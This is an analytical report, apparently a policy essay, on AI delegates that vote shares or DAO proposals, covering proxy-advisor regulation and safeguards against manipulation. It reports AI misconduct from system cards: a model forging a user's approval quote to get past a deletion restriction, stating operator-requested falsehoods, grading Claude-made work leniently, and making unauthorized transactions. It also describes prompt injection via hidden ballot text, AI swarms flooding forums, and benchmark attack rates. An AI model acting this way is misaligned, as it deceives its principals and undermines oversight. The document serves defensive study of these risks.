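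Chatbots built to persuade can change people's minds. David Rand of Cornell University and his colleagues built one version to win Kamala Harris supporters over to Donald Trump and another to do the reverse. Rand told Marketplace that conversations averaging about six minutes had effects three or four times larger than those of a standard political ad. But a candidate who edits a website can only change some of the facts a chatbot finds, and can't give it a new goal, such as persuading voters.

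### Sites that seed content for AI systems

Some partisan websites pose as local newspapers. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots cite them. Seven chatbots cited such sites in 48.2 percent of 168 answers, from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT (quoted in Slashdot, *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

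NewsGuard based its questions on stories those sites had recently covered, so the chatbots would cite the sites much less often when answering voters' questions in general. A citation also does not prove that the site changed the answer, but in 7.7 percent of answers the chatbot's text cited only those sites.

Foreign governments also want to sway AI readers. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) infer in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. If so, false stories could enter a model's training data and last longer there than anything the model finds through a web search.

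Recent tests of chatbots' answers are fairly reassuring. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated narratives from another Russian operation 31.75 percent of the time, according to Lawfare. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked newer systems 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement. The narratives in the second test were also at most nine months old, so it tested how chatbots handle what they find online more than whether propaganda has affected their training.

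### Coordinated groups of AI agents

A campaign could use AI to simulate a crowd of people as well as to write the content. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tend to be detectable because they post the same text at the same time, which a swarm could avoid.

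The article describes no swarm already at work. It combines documented events with predictions, and is open about the difference.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Documented |
| Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented |
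| The Pravda network writes for AI systems | Inferred from its design and low human traffic |
| One operator could run thousands of AI personas and test millions of messages | Forecast |
| Swarms could create a false impression of majority agreement and so shift public opinion | Forecast, which the article calls a conditional claim |

The 2016 result is the best reason for doubt, because an operation can produce a lot of content without changing anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign, and that AI could remove their limits on cost and speed. That is reasonable, but cheaper messages aren't necessarily more persuasive. The Russian accounts also reached mostly a small group of heavy users, and a swarm would have to overcome that problem too.

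A swarm could reach a delegate more easily than it could reach the public. If a DAO's AI delegate reads the whole discussion forum before each vote, a swarm promoting a grant could post 200 differently worded messages of support, and the delegate would read them all. The swarm wouldn't have to attract followers or hold anyone's attention.

### Whether anyone has changed a real vote this way

None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone changing a live vote by manipulating an AI delegate. Lloyd's comes closest, since a chatbot's voting advice did change, but nobody has identified a voter who followed it. The hidden instructions described above were in academic papers, résumés and court filings, not in proxy statements.

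Researchers could easily check proxy statements by scanning years of them on EDGAR, the SEC's database, with a detector like the one Zhang and colleagues used on résumés. But a scan would not catch a company that had tested 50 drafts on an AI model and filed the most persuasive one, because the published text would look like any other board's argument.

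## How regulators have responded to proxy advisors and automated voting

American regulators first pressed investment managers to vote their clients' shares, then objected to how they did it. Many of the resulting rules depend on whose money is at stake and who controls the vote. Neither changes when software fills in the ballot, so these rules could also apply to AI delegates, although regulators did not write them for that purpose.

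### A duty to vote and permission to outsource it

A manager that doesn't vote its clients' shares saves work, and one that votes them to support friendly companies may win business. The Department of Labor addressed both problems for private pension plans in its 1988 "Avon letter", which stated that managing a plan's shares includes voting them and that the manager must vote for the exclusive benefit of the plan's participants.

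The SEC's 2003 rule on voting policies applied a similar principle to the managers it oversees. The SEC did not require managers to vote on every ballot, and said they could refrain when voting would cost the client more than it was worth. Yet almost all managers came to promise to vote on everything, according to *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) by Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers.

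Many managers also had conflicts of interest. For example, a manager might run a company's pension plan and vote on the pay of the executives who had hired it. In 2004, SEC staff indicated in letters to two proxy advisors, ISS and Egan-Jones, that a manager could avoid such a conflict by voting as an independent proxy advisor recommended.

This moved the decision from the conflicted manager to a firm that might have conflicts too, such as consulting work for issuers. Managers also began to outsource votes in which they had no conflict. Daly concedes that the SEC "did not step in quickly enough". SEC staff withdrew both letters in September 2018.

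These policies, which critics often blame for the proxy advisors' power, probably contributed to it but can't fully explain it. ISS told Congress that it was founded in 1985, three years before the Avon letter (*Testimony at the Committee on Financial Services’s hearing*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Managers with thousands of ballots would also have reason to share the cost of research even without encouragement from regulators.

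### What managers had to check after 2019

A year after the staff withdrew the letters, the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) said that managers who rely on outside advice should investigate enough to reasonably believe that their votes are not based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

According to Rose, the guidance suggests that a manager could sample the votes that an advisor's software has filled in before the software submits them. The manager could also have a procedure for considering new information from the company or from the sponsor of a shareholder proposal, and could look more closely at contested votes and at subjects its policy doesn't cover. At least once a year, the manager should review whether its voting policies are working.

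These suggestions carry over easily to an AI delegate, but their value depends on which votes the manager samples. Suppose interested parties have captured a delegate on 30 of the 30,000 items it votes on each year. If the manager checks 300 votes at random, it has only a 26 percent chance of picking any of the 30. If all 30 are among the 1,000 most contested items and the manager samples its 300 at random from those, it is almost certain to pick at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognize that something was wrong with the vote.

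### The 2020 rule that hardly took effect

The next rule applied to the proxy advisors. Companies had complained that advisors made mistakes and that investors voted before anyone could correct the errors. In November 2019, the SEC considered making advisors switch off pre-filled votes on contested matters. Clients who did nothing would then have abstained.

The final rule, issued in July 2020, was milder. The SEC decided that switching off automatic votes could create time pressure and raise clients' costs. Instead, it classified proxy advice as a form of solicitation, the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. Advisors could avoid the usual filing requirements if they disclosed their conflicts of interest, showed companies the advice no later than clients received it, and gave clients a way to learn of any reply from the company. The SEC also warned in the rule that leaving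 out important facts about an advisor's methods, sources or conflicts could make its advice misleading.

The SEC exempted advice based on clients' custom policies from the conditions about companies' replies. According to Rose, it reasoned that an advisor's standard report contained most of the research behind the custom ones, so a company that saw the standard report could correct most mistakes. That reasoning would not apply to an advisor that no longer produced a standard report.

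A companion document, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2020), dealt with robo-voting. It advised that if a manager learned, after software had filled in its votes but before the deadline, that a company had answered a proxy advisor's recommendation, the manager would probably have to consider the answer before voting. It also suggested that managers tell clients when they vote automatically.

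The SEC soon undid most of this. In June 2021, after a change of administration, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcing the rule while the SEC reconsidered it. In 2022, the SEC dropped the conditions about companies' replies and the warning about misleading advice, but kept the conflict disclosures. According to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Commissioner Herren Lee on proxy voting final rule*, the SEC also rescinded the 2020 supplement on robo-voting in response to comments that earlier guidance made it unnecessary.

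In 2024, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that the SEC had not adequately justified its reversal, while the Sixth Circuit upheld it. A separate lawsuit by ISS made that dispute largely irrelevant. In July 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that a firm does not "solicit" votes by giving clients the voting advice they pay for, so the SEC had no authority to treat that advice as solicitation. The conflict disclosures depended on the same definition, so they lost their legal basis too.

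The 2020 rule therefore provides hardly any evidence on whether showing companies the advice improves it, because there was no voting season in which the conditions about companies' replies were in effect and the SEC was prepared to enforce them.

### Robo-voting in 2019 and 2020

Rose looked for signs that managers had changed their behavior in anticipation. The number of institutions that met his strict definition of robo-voting fell by 5.8 percent between 2019 and 2020, which implies a drop from 121 to 114. The assets they managed fell by 3.6 percent.

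The 2020 voting season came after the SEC had issued its guidance and proposed its rule, so these could have contributed to the decline. But Rose had only two years of data and no comparison group of institutions outside the SEC's reach, and a fall of seven institutions could easily be ordinary variation. He suggests only that the decline "may reflect" closer attention to compliance.

The changes at individual institutions make a regulatory effect harder to see. Rose counts 33 institutions that started robo-voting, 24 that stopped, and three that were left out of the 2019 count because they had voted on too few items that year. These changes would have raised the total by 12, but it fell by seven. Another 19 institutions must therefore have left the count without being recorded as stopping, perhaps because their records were missing.

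Twenty-five of the new robo-voters had changed their voting policies to match a proxy advisor's. One of them, Segall Bryant & Hamill, agreed with ISS on 97.2 percent of votes in 2019 and 99.7 percent in 2020. Its new policy described its reliance on ISS in much more detail and committed the firm to an annual review of ISS's independence and guidelines. The firm may have responded to the SEC by relying on ISS more and documenting that reliance better. A manager could do the same with an AI delegate, and its compliance documents would improve even if its staff reviewed no more ballots than before.

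### The campaign against ISS and Glass Lewis

Executive Order 14366, which President Trump issued on December 11, 2025, directs the SEC's chairman to consider whether proxy advisors should register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest, especially on diversity and environmental issues. The SEC must also examine whether managers breach their duties by following proxy advisors' advice on "non-pecuniary factors", meaning considerations other than money.

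The order also raises the question of when investors who use the same advisor become a group under section 13(d) of the securities laws. Investors who act together and own more than 5 percent of a company must disclose this to the SEC. If following the same advisor were enough to make investors a group, following the same AI model might be too. That would greatly expand the law, since a group normally requires some agreement among its members, and two managers whose software runs on the same model may not know they share it.

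The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to examine with the Attorney General whether proxy advisors compete unfairly or fail to disclose conflicts, according to JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*. BCLP's *Proxy Advisors Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the Labor Department must revise its rules on pension plans' use of proxy advisors.

Bloomberg Law's *Proxy Advisers Glass Lewis, ISS Probed by US Antitrust Regulator* (2025) reports that the FTC had begun investigating whether the two firms broke antitrust law by advising shareholders on politically charged topics. In August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying that it did not then plan to challenge the creation of ISS under the antitrust laws. The department explained that the market had changed and that two firms now dominated it (*Proxy Advisors*, 2026).

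By withdrawing the letter, the department removed a document that ISS could have cited in its defense. The withdrawal was not an accusation against ISS, and Paul, Weiss (2026) points out that the department had always reserved the right to sue if ISS's actual operations harmed competition.

Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have each sued ISS since late 2025, alleging that it put sustainability goals ahead of investors' returns. The courts had not ruled on the allegations when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* described the cases. Texas also sued Glass Lewis under the state's deceptive trade practices law, accusing the firm of marketing its advice as objective while taking environmental, social and diversity considerations into account. Glass Lewis replies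 that its recommendations draw on decades of research and aim at long-term shareholder value, according to Intelligize's *Return to Sender*.

Glass Lewis plans to replace its standard recommendations with customized advice in 2027. Critics could then no longer accuse it of imposing one opinion on the whole market, but regulators would lose the single public policy they could check its advice against.

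### Disclosure laws in Texas and Europe

Texas has tried to regulate proxy advice directly, through a 2025 law that covers advice about companies based or incorporated in the state. If an advisor considers non-financial factors, it must tell its clients that the advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest and post a similar statement on its website.

Advisors and the state disagree about what counts as financial. Suppose ISS supports a report on an oil company's climate risks because it thinks those risks could lower the share price. The law could require ISS to say that this advice isn't purely in shareholders' financial interest, which ISS would consider false. The same applies to advice on a shareholder proposal if it contradicts the board and comes without a written economic analysis. Advice that agrees with the board doesn't need the analysis.

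ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing among other things that the Texas law violated their freedom of speech. In August 2025, days before the law took effect, a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing it against the two firms but did not settle whether it is constitutional. An AI company could raise the same free-speech objection if a state required it to attach warnings to particular voting advice.

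Under a 2017 European Union directive on shareholder rights, proxy advisors must disclose how they work, regardless of what they advise. An advisor must report which code of conduct it follows, or explain why it follows none. Each year it must publish the main features of its methods and models, its main sources and its procedures for ensuring quality. It must also tell clients promptly about conflicts of interest that could influence its advice.

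This approach gives neither management nor activists an advantage. The disclosures cover much of what a principal would want to know about an AI delegate, but they help only if somebody reads them. The directive also has separate rules for investors, which may have had some effect. In one example from Rose, Fisher Investments' agreement with ISS fell from 99.8 to 97.3 percent after Fisher published new engagement policies to comply with European rules, but a single firm could have changed its voting for many reasons.

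### The SEC's December 2026 release

In early December 2026, the SEC published Release IA-7041, *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It restates two duties for managers that vote their clients' shares. The duty of care requires a manager to understand the client's objectives reasonably well and to vote in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires the manager to disclose all material facts about the relationship, including conflicts of interest, and to obtain informed consent to those conflicts.

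A manager that hires a proxy advisor should also review how the advisor identifies and handles its own conflicts of interest, for example by checking whether the advisor's policies provide for adequate disclosure. A footnote to this point cites a 1951 Supreme Court case that held a bankruptcy trustee liable for breaches his agents committed with his knowledge. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins similarly said, two days after announcing the release, that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisors (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026)).

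The release's main message is that managers don't have to vote. It concentrates on passive strategies, such as index funds, which buy shares according to a formula instead of judging each company. A manager and its client can agree on several arrangements, which Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes:

- The manager doesn't vote, or votes only to abstain.
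- It votes only on specified matters, such as mergers and contested board elections.
- It uses mirror voting, casting the fund's shares in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes.
- It uses pass-through voting, so the fund's votes reflect the preferences of its investors.

The manager must disclose the arrangement fully, and the client must give informed consent. But when the client is a mutual fund, the fund's board sets the scope of the manager's voting authority, so the fund's investors don't each have to agree. If a contract gives a manager broad discretion without mentioning votes, the SEC assumes the manager has authority to vote.

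An interested party would gain nothing by capturing a delegate that only abstains or mirrors other shareholders' votes, because such a delegate makes no judgment about the proposal. However, mirror voting increases the influence of everyone else. Suppose index funds hold 25 of a company's 100 votes and its founder holds 15. If the index funds mirror the other 75 votes, the founder's 15 count for 15/75, or 20 percent of the result. A proxy advisor or AI delegate that could move 6 votes among the other shareholders would now move 8, including the mirrored votes.

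Not voting has the same effect where a company counts only votes for and against. Under some companies' rules, an abstention works like a vote against. Abstentions also help a meeting reach its quorum, the minimum attendance it needs to be valid. The release cites a 2026 study estimating that about 3 percent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part.

Pass-through voting spreads control more widely. According to Almazora, more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 the year before. In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 55 percent expressed strong interest in such programs, but only a small share of eligible assets participates in Vanguard's own program. Many people seem to want the option more than they want to use it, so an AI agent that chose for them could become popular.

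The release doesn't mention AI in its discussion of managers' duties or its answer to the question about passive strategies, and neither Almazora nor EconoTimes reports any guidance on AI. The duties in the release apply to managers whatever tools they use. But the SEC's suggestions about reviewing conflicts refer to a "proxy advisory firm", and it is unclear whether that term covers a company that only rents out a language model.

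### Daly's case for AI agents

Daly, by contrast, ended his January 2026 speech by praising AI, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). He said that AI, done right, "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". He imagined an agent that could review hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with a manager's stated values and recommend votes at almost no cost. People would need to train such agents and review their output, and managers would have to consider whether the process was transparent and auditable.

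Daly was speaking for himself, so managers can't treat this as a rule, and he did not say how much review is enough. If staff study every ballot as carefully as the agent did, most of the savings disappear. Earlier in the speech, Daly remarked on how much effort it takes to override a proxy advisor's default votes, and overriding an AI agent's default votes would also take effort.

Daly also asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise when its votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to a proxy advisor's standard policy. Managers that use AI could check how often they depart from its recommendations. A low rate may mean that the recommendations are good, so managers would also need to check whether staff had reasons for agreeing.

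In July 2026, Daly again encouraged managers to discuss their voting practices with SEC staff, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026). A manager unsure how much of an AI agent's work to review could ask the staff about it.

### Unaccountable power or a check on management

Daly and Atkins both complain that proxy advisors influence companies without owning shares in them. An owner who supports a bad policy loses money when the share price falls, while an advisor may lose nothing unless its clients notice and leave.

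Defenders of proxy advisors reply that investors choose to buy the advice and can ignore it. ISS describes proxy advisors as a market-based service and says it invites companies, investors and the public to comment on its standard policy. Defenders also argue that executives dislike proxy advisors mainly because they help scattered shareholders oppose excessive pay and weak boards, and that regulation gives executives a way to weaken that check.

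The evidence supports part of each argument. The market is concentrated, and proxy advisors' recommendations change enough votes to matter. But Daly's description of the recommendations as potential "industry-wide fiats" overstates their influence, because clients often use custom policies, and the funds that robo-vote with ISS or Glass Lewis cast only about 1 percent of votes.

The SEC's other recent decisions make the defenders' suspicion easier to understand. In November 2025, its staff stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving shareholder proposals off the ballot. In September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that governs when companies must include them. State law and companies' governing documents would then determine whether a proposal like the one on Microsoft's ballot could appear. Atkins (2026) says in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind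 Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that the SEC lacks the authority to regulate these proposals and isn't trying to silence shareholders. A second SEC proposal would give companies more freedom to vote shareholders' proxies on matters not on the company's ballot, unless shareholders opted out.

Shareholder proposals have already fallen from 951 in 2025 to 789 in 2026, according to Broadridge figures that Almazora cites. The SEC's policies may have contributed to the drop, but the totals don't show how much.

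SEC staff have also allowed companies to run programs that automatically vote individual shareholders' shares as the board recommends, even as the agency's leaders criticize managers for automatically following proxy advisors. Hunter reports that shareholder activists see the programs as a further loss of influence. There is a reasonable legal distinction, because an individual may vote their own shares carelessly, while a manager owes a duty to clients. But the voter doesn't read the ballot in either case, and only the company programs are certain to help management.

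Each of these rules can fairly be judged by whether it treats both sides of a vote the same way. The 2019 guidance does, since it mentions new information from the sponsors of shareholder proposals as well as from companies. The 2020 rule gave early access to advice to companies but not to those sponsors. The Texas law requires an economic analysis only from advisors who disagree with the board. Regulators could make the same mistake with AI delegates by giving issuers, but not their opponents, a right to inspect and correct a delegate's analysis.

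### Which duties reach an AI delegate

| Delegate | Who owes the principal a duty | What existing American rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A registered manager's in-house system | The manager | How much of the system's work a person must review |
| An AI service that sells voting recommendations to managers | The manager, and the vendor under its contract | Whether the vendor must register or disclose its conflicts publicly |
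| A general-purpose model that a manager rents | The manager | Whether the manager must investigate the model supplier's interests |
| A consumer's own voting agent | Usually nobody under the rules on investment managers | Who checks the agent's defaults, sources and sponsors |

Existing rules cover in-house systems best. JPMorgan, for example, owes clients the same duties whether Proxy IQ or an outside advisor prepares the research. If a false claim in a proxy statement misled the system, a breach would depend on whether JPMorgan had investigated reasonably, given what it knew about the software's weaknesses. A manager would have a much weaker defense if it knew its system followed hidden instructions and kept using it without safeguards.

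An AI vendor is further from the principal than the manager is. If the vendor sells finished recommendations, it closely resembles a proxy advisor, and the manager should review its conflicts of interest as it would review those of ISS. The resemblance is weaker if the vendor rents out a general-purpose model and the manager writes the instructions. The manager's duty of care still applies, but a small manager has little chance of finding out how a large AI company trained its model. Even if the SEC required every proxy advisor to register, as the executive order asks it to consider, the requirement might not cover an AI company whose model they all used.

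AI agents that consumers use to vote their own shares have the least protection. The SEC's voting rule covers managers that vote for clients, and a consumer who votes through an app may have no such manager. The ruling in the ISS case also makes it harder to regulate an app as a solicitor of votes if it only answers its user's questions. The situation would be different if an issuer paid the app to favor its side, because the issuer would clearly be seeking votes, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

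Consumer protection law fills part of this gap. A vendor that calls its agent independent while taking money from issuers could face a deception claim, and Texas's case against Glass Lewis rests on a similar theory about advice marketed as objective. But such cases usually come after the harm, and someone has to discover the payment first. The claim would also be harder to make if the vendor hadn't promised independence.

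Voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate or a ballot measure get even less protection from the securities laws. Anti-fraud and election laws may apply to particular conduct, but no rule on proxy advice requires the chatbot's operator to act in the voter's best interest.

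## Safeguards for AI voting delegates and the evidence for them

Investment managers owe their clients reasonable care, but the rules don't specify which precautions make an AI delegate hard for interested parties to influence. Each precaution protects against only some kinds of influence. A filter that strips hidden text from a ballot, for example, doesn't correct a slanted voting policy. Developers have tested defenses against prompt injection extensively, though mostly on tasks other than voting, but hardly anyone has tested whether disclosures or logs keep a delegate voting in its principal's interest.

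### Ballot text

An operator can first make sure the delegate reads only what a shareholder could see. Software can delete invisible characters and white or microscopic text, or it can take an image of each page and pass on only the words that appear in it. Deleting invisible characters would have stopped the hidden message in Hall's first attack. Filtering costs almost nothing per ballot, but a crude filter also deletes useful material, such as the chart descriptions that issuers add for blind readers. The operator should therefore tell the principal what the filter removed, which would also expose anyone who had hidden an instruction. The filter can't protect the delegate from visible text.

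The operator can also keep its own instructions apart from the documents. In the simplest version, it labels the ballot as material to read and relies on the model's training to obey only the instructions outside it. A stricter version uses two models. The first, which does not vote, reads the ballot and fills in a form stating what the proposal asks for, what it would cost and how the board replied. The second decides the vote after seeing only the form and the principal's policy. The form has no field for an order to vote for the proposal, but a false claim can still be entered as fact, and the form may leave out conditions that matter. A similar step in Gudiño-Rosero's experiment helped only modestly.

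Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which people tried prompt injection on AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition and builds a benchmark from such competitions with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests), Anthropic used a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

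| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24 and 53 percent. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. That single-attack figure doesn't fit an issuer that has rehearsed on the same model, because the issuer would have made many more attempts, even though it files only one proxy statement per meeting.

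Small differences between scores in the table mean little, because Anthropic tested its models without their special filters against injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Scores also become outdated as attackers learn. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a score of 2.0 percent on an earlier version of the benchmark, less than half its score on the later one, although the test setup had also changed. Newer models have since come out, including Claude Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Attackers who keep adapting their text to a particular system succeed more often than fixed tests like these suggest.

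In a separate test of agents that browse the web, Anthropic made 10 attacks in each of 110 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 2.64 percent of the attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when one filter inspected what the model read and another checked each action before the model took it. An operator that rents a model for its own voting software would need to find out whether it gets the same filters.

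The second filter would probably be less useful for a voting delegate. It can stop an agent from emailing out a password file, because that action is suspicious in itself. But casting votes is the delegate's job, and a wrong vote looks like any other vote. Gray Swan's benchmark likewise measures whether attackers can cause harms like data theft and unauthorized payments, so a misleading ballot might still change the recommendation of an agent with a low score.

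PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes a little closer, because its tasks include analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Some of its attacks worked even on Gemini 4 Carbon. But PromptArmor is a security vendor with a reason to advertise successful attacks, and *FrontierBreach* too measures consequences such as stolen data and ransomware instead of slanted advice.

A delegate also needs some protection from false claims of support. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall recommends giving the delegate detailed instructions to focus on what a proposal would require the company to do and to discount statements about who backs it. The delegate could treat each claim of support as unverified until it finds the supporter's own statement.

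There is little evidence for this. A detailed policy made Hall's ISS imitation harder to sway but did not stop his attack on it. The rule also discards true endorsements that the delegate can't confirm in time, which is a drawback for principals who want to follow particular investors. And it doesn't protect against false statements about the company itself, because the delegate is supposed to consider statements of that kind.

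### Other sources

An operator can guard against planted websites and forum posts by requiring the delegate to trace each important claim to a primary document, such as a company's filing with the SEC or a fund's published voting record. The delegate quotes the passage it relied on, and a separate program checks that the passage exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails the check is left out of the analysis or marked with a warning.

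This would catch many fabrications. If a dozen websites report that a company has already published the study a proposal asks for, the delegate can look for the study. It works less well on claims about how other shareholders will vote, because funds usually publish their votes after the meeting. A delegate that reads "BlackRock supports this proposal" may find no evidence either way before the deadline, and should then leave the claim out.

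A filing proves who made a statement and when, but not that the statement is true. Microsoft's description of its human rights checks and JLens's campaign against Proposal 9 both came from interested parties and reached shareholders through SEC filings. A delegate that reads only filings would also miss reporting and research that might contradict them. It would be safer to let the delegate read more widely but require stronger support for claims that would change its vote. The operator should label checked claims carefully, since Kumar and Chopra found that models readily accept false answers attributed to a "verified" source. If the checking program wrongly approves a claim, the label could make the delegate more likely to believe it.

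No one appears to have tested this safeguard on ballots. OpenAI tested a related danger, using a simulated message board full of posts telling an agent to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging for DAO delegates that read forums, but a campaign would be more likely to fill a forum with praise for its grant proposal than with instructions to act improperly.

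### Instructions and voting policy

Principals need to know what a delegate's instructions are and when they change, because the instructions apply to every ballot. An operator can publish its voting policy with a version number and log each change, the reason for it and who asked for it. If a business lobby persuades the operator to oppose reports that overlap with existing disclosure, the log will show the new instruction and the lobby's name.

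Lee and Souther could compare ISS's advice with its guidelines only because ISS publishes the guidelines. They write for ECGI that their model agreed with ISS more often where the guidelines were explicit than where they were subjective. An AI delegate's compliance with a published policy would be hard to check if the policy only required support for "reasonable" requests for disclosure. More explicit rules are easier to audit, but they handle unusual proposals badly.

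Publishing the policy also doesn't show that the delegate follows it. For that, the operator has to keep the records an investigation would need, including which model produced each recommendation. The model can vary even when the operator changes nothing. During the Gray Swan tests, Anthropic's safety filters rerouted 23 percent of Fable 5.1 requests to an older model. Most of these were coding tasks, so the share would probably be much smaller for ballots, but an auditor would still want to know which model answered.

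Lee and Souther ran their model in a setting that always gives the same answer to the same input, so anyone with the model can repeat their work. An operator that rents a model may not have that option, and the supplier may later retire the model. Saved records are then the only way to find out what happened. They take little storage, but they can contain private information about the principal, and an operator could alter them unless someone else holds a copy.

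### The operator

Principals can reasonably ask an operator to disclose which issuers, activists and campaigns pay it, and how much. This disclosure is most useful beside the recommendation it might affect. If the operator's parent company is earning a fee on a merger, a pension fund should see that in the advice on the deal, without having to search a general conflicts policy. Hall's article ends with a disclosure of this kind, listing consulting income from Meta and the venture capital firm a16z crypto.

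A log of contacts covers influence that doesn't involve money. It would record each call or message from an interested party about a ballot or a policy, what the party asked for and what the operator did about it. Suppose the log shows 40 requests from issuers and five from sponsors of shareholder proposals, and the operator granted about half of each. It treated both sides alike, but issuers obtained 20 changes and sponsors two or three. A principal who read the log could ask whether anybody had looked for errors that issuers had no reason to report.

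Outsiders have difficulty checking ISS's firewall, which suggests that disclosure should make favoritism easier to detect. Nobody appears to have measured whether it would also reduce favoritism by AI delegates. Some issuers will object to publishing their business relationships, and a strict contact log may discourage honest corrections. The operator could lessen that discouragement by releasing the log's details after the vote.

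These measures depend on the operator's honesty, because the operator can leave a phone call out of the log. The model may not protect the principal either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, was more willing than recent Claude models to follow an operator's instructions to state things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. A model might well judge a slightly slanted summary of a shareholder proposal to be low-harm. An outside auditor with access to the operator's records and accounts would be a better check, but expensive for a small voting app.

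### The principal

A delegate can check that it has understood its principal by showing how it would apply a stated value. If the principal favors "long-term value", the delegate can list five past proposals, say how it would have voted on each, and ask whether the principal agrees. If a campaign supplied the principal's statement, the delegate should say so and include at least one example where another group with similar values would vote differently.

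This takes perhaps ten minutes, and most people would probably do it once at most. In Habermolt, interviews produced more distinctive opinions than agents' memories of their users did, which offers some support for asking about specific topics. But the examples can steer the answers. An operator that wanted more votes for management could illustrate "long-term value" with five badly drafted shareholder proposals. The principal should be able to see how the operator chose the examples, and the delegate should ask again from time to time because people change their minds.

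The principal can then limit review to the votes most likely to go wrong. The delegate could ask the principal for a decision when its policy doesn't clearly apply, when outside advisors disagree, when its operator does business with the issuer, or when rewording the proposal changes its advice. If a manager votes on 30,000 items a year and finds 3 percent contested, it would have 900 to review. At 20 minutes each, that is 300 hours, or about two months of one person's time. A pension fund could assign staff to this, but someone with shares in 50 companies might not want to spend even two hours on review.

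OpenAI has tested rules that make an agent ask for approval before actions such as purchases. In simulated workplaces with confusing instructions, the rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, and that of the more careful GPT-6 Astra from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. The rules help, but an agent sometimes fails to recognize that it should ask. A captured delegate might have the same problem, because a text that persuades it to support a proposal could also persuade it that the vote is routine. Where possible, software outside the model should decide which votes need review, using facts such as the type of proposal and the operator's list of clients.

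The approval should also go straight from the principal to the voting platform, so that the delegate can't invent it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, so this is rare, but it is easy to prevent.

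Having a second AI model do the reviewing is cheaper and may catch plain mistakes. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded work slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced it. Using a reviewing model from another company that isn't told who wrote the recommendation would avoid that particular problem.

### Hypothetical audit: 200 reworded proposals

An operator or outside auditor can test a delegate before anyone attacks it by checking whether its advice changes with wording that shouldn't matter. Hall suggests that AI companies build tools to warn users when a delegate's advice changes this way.

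Suppose an auditor collects 200 past shareholder proposals and rewrites each one without changing what it asks. "Report on whether the company's human rights checks are effective" might become "Publish an assessment of how well the company identifies human rights problems". Two people who don't know the delegate's answers confirm that each pair makes the same request. The delegate then advises on both versions of each proposal, using the same policy and background documents.

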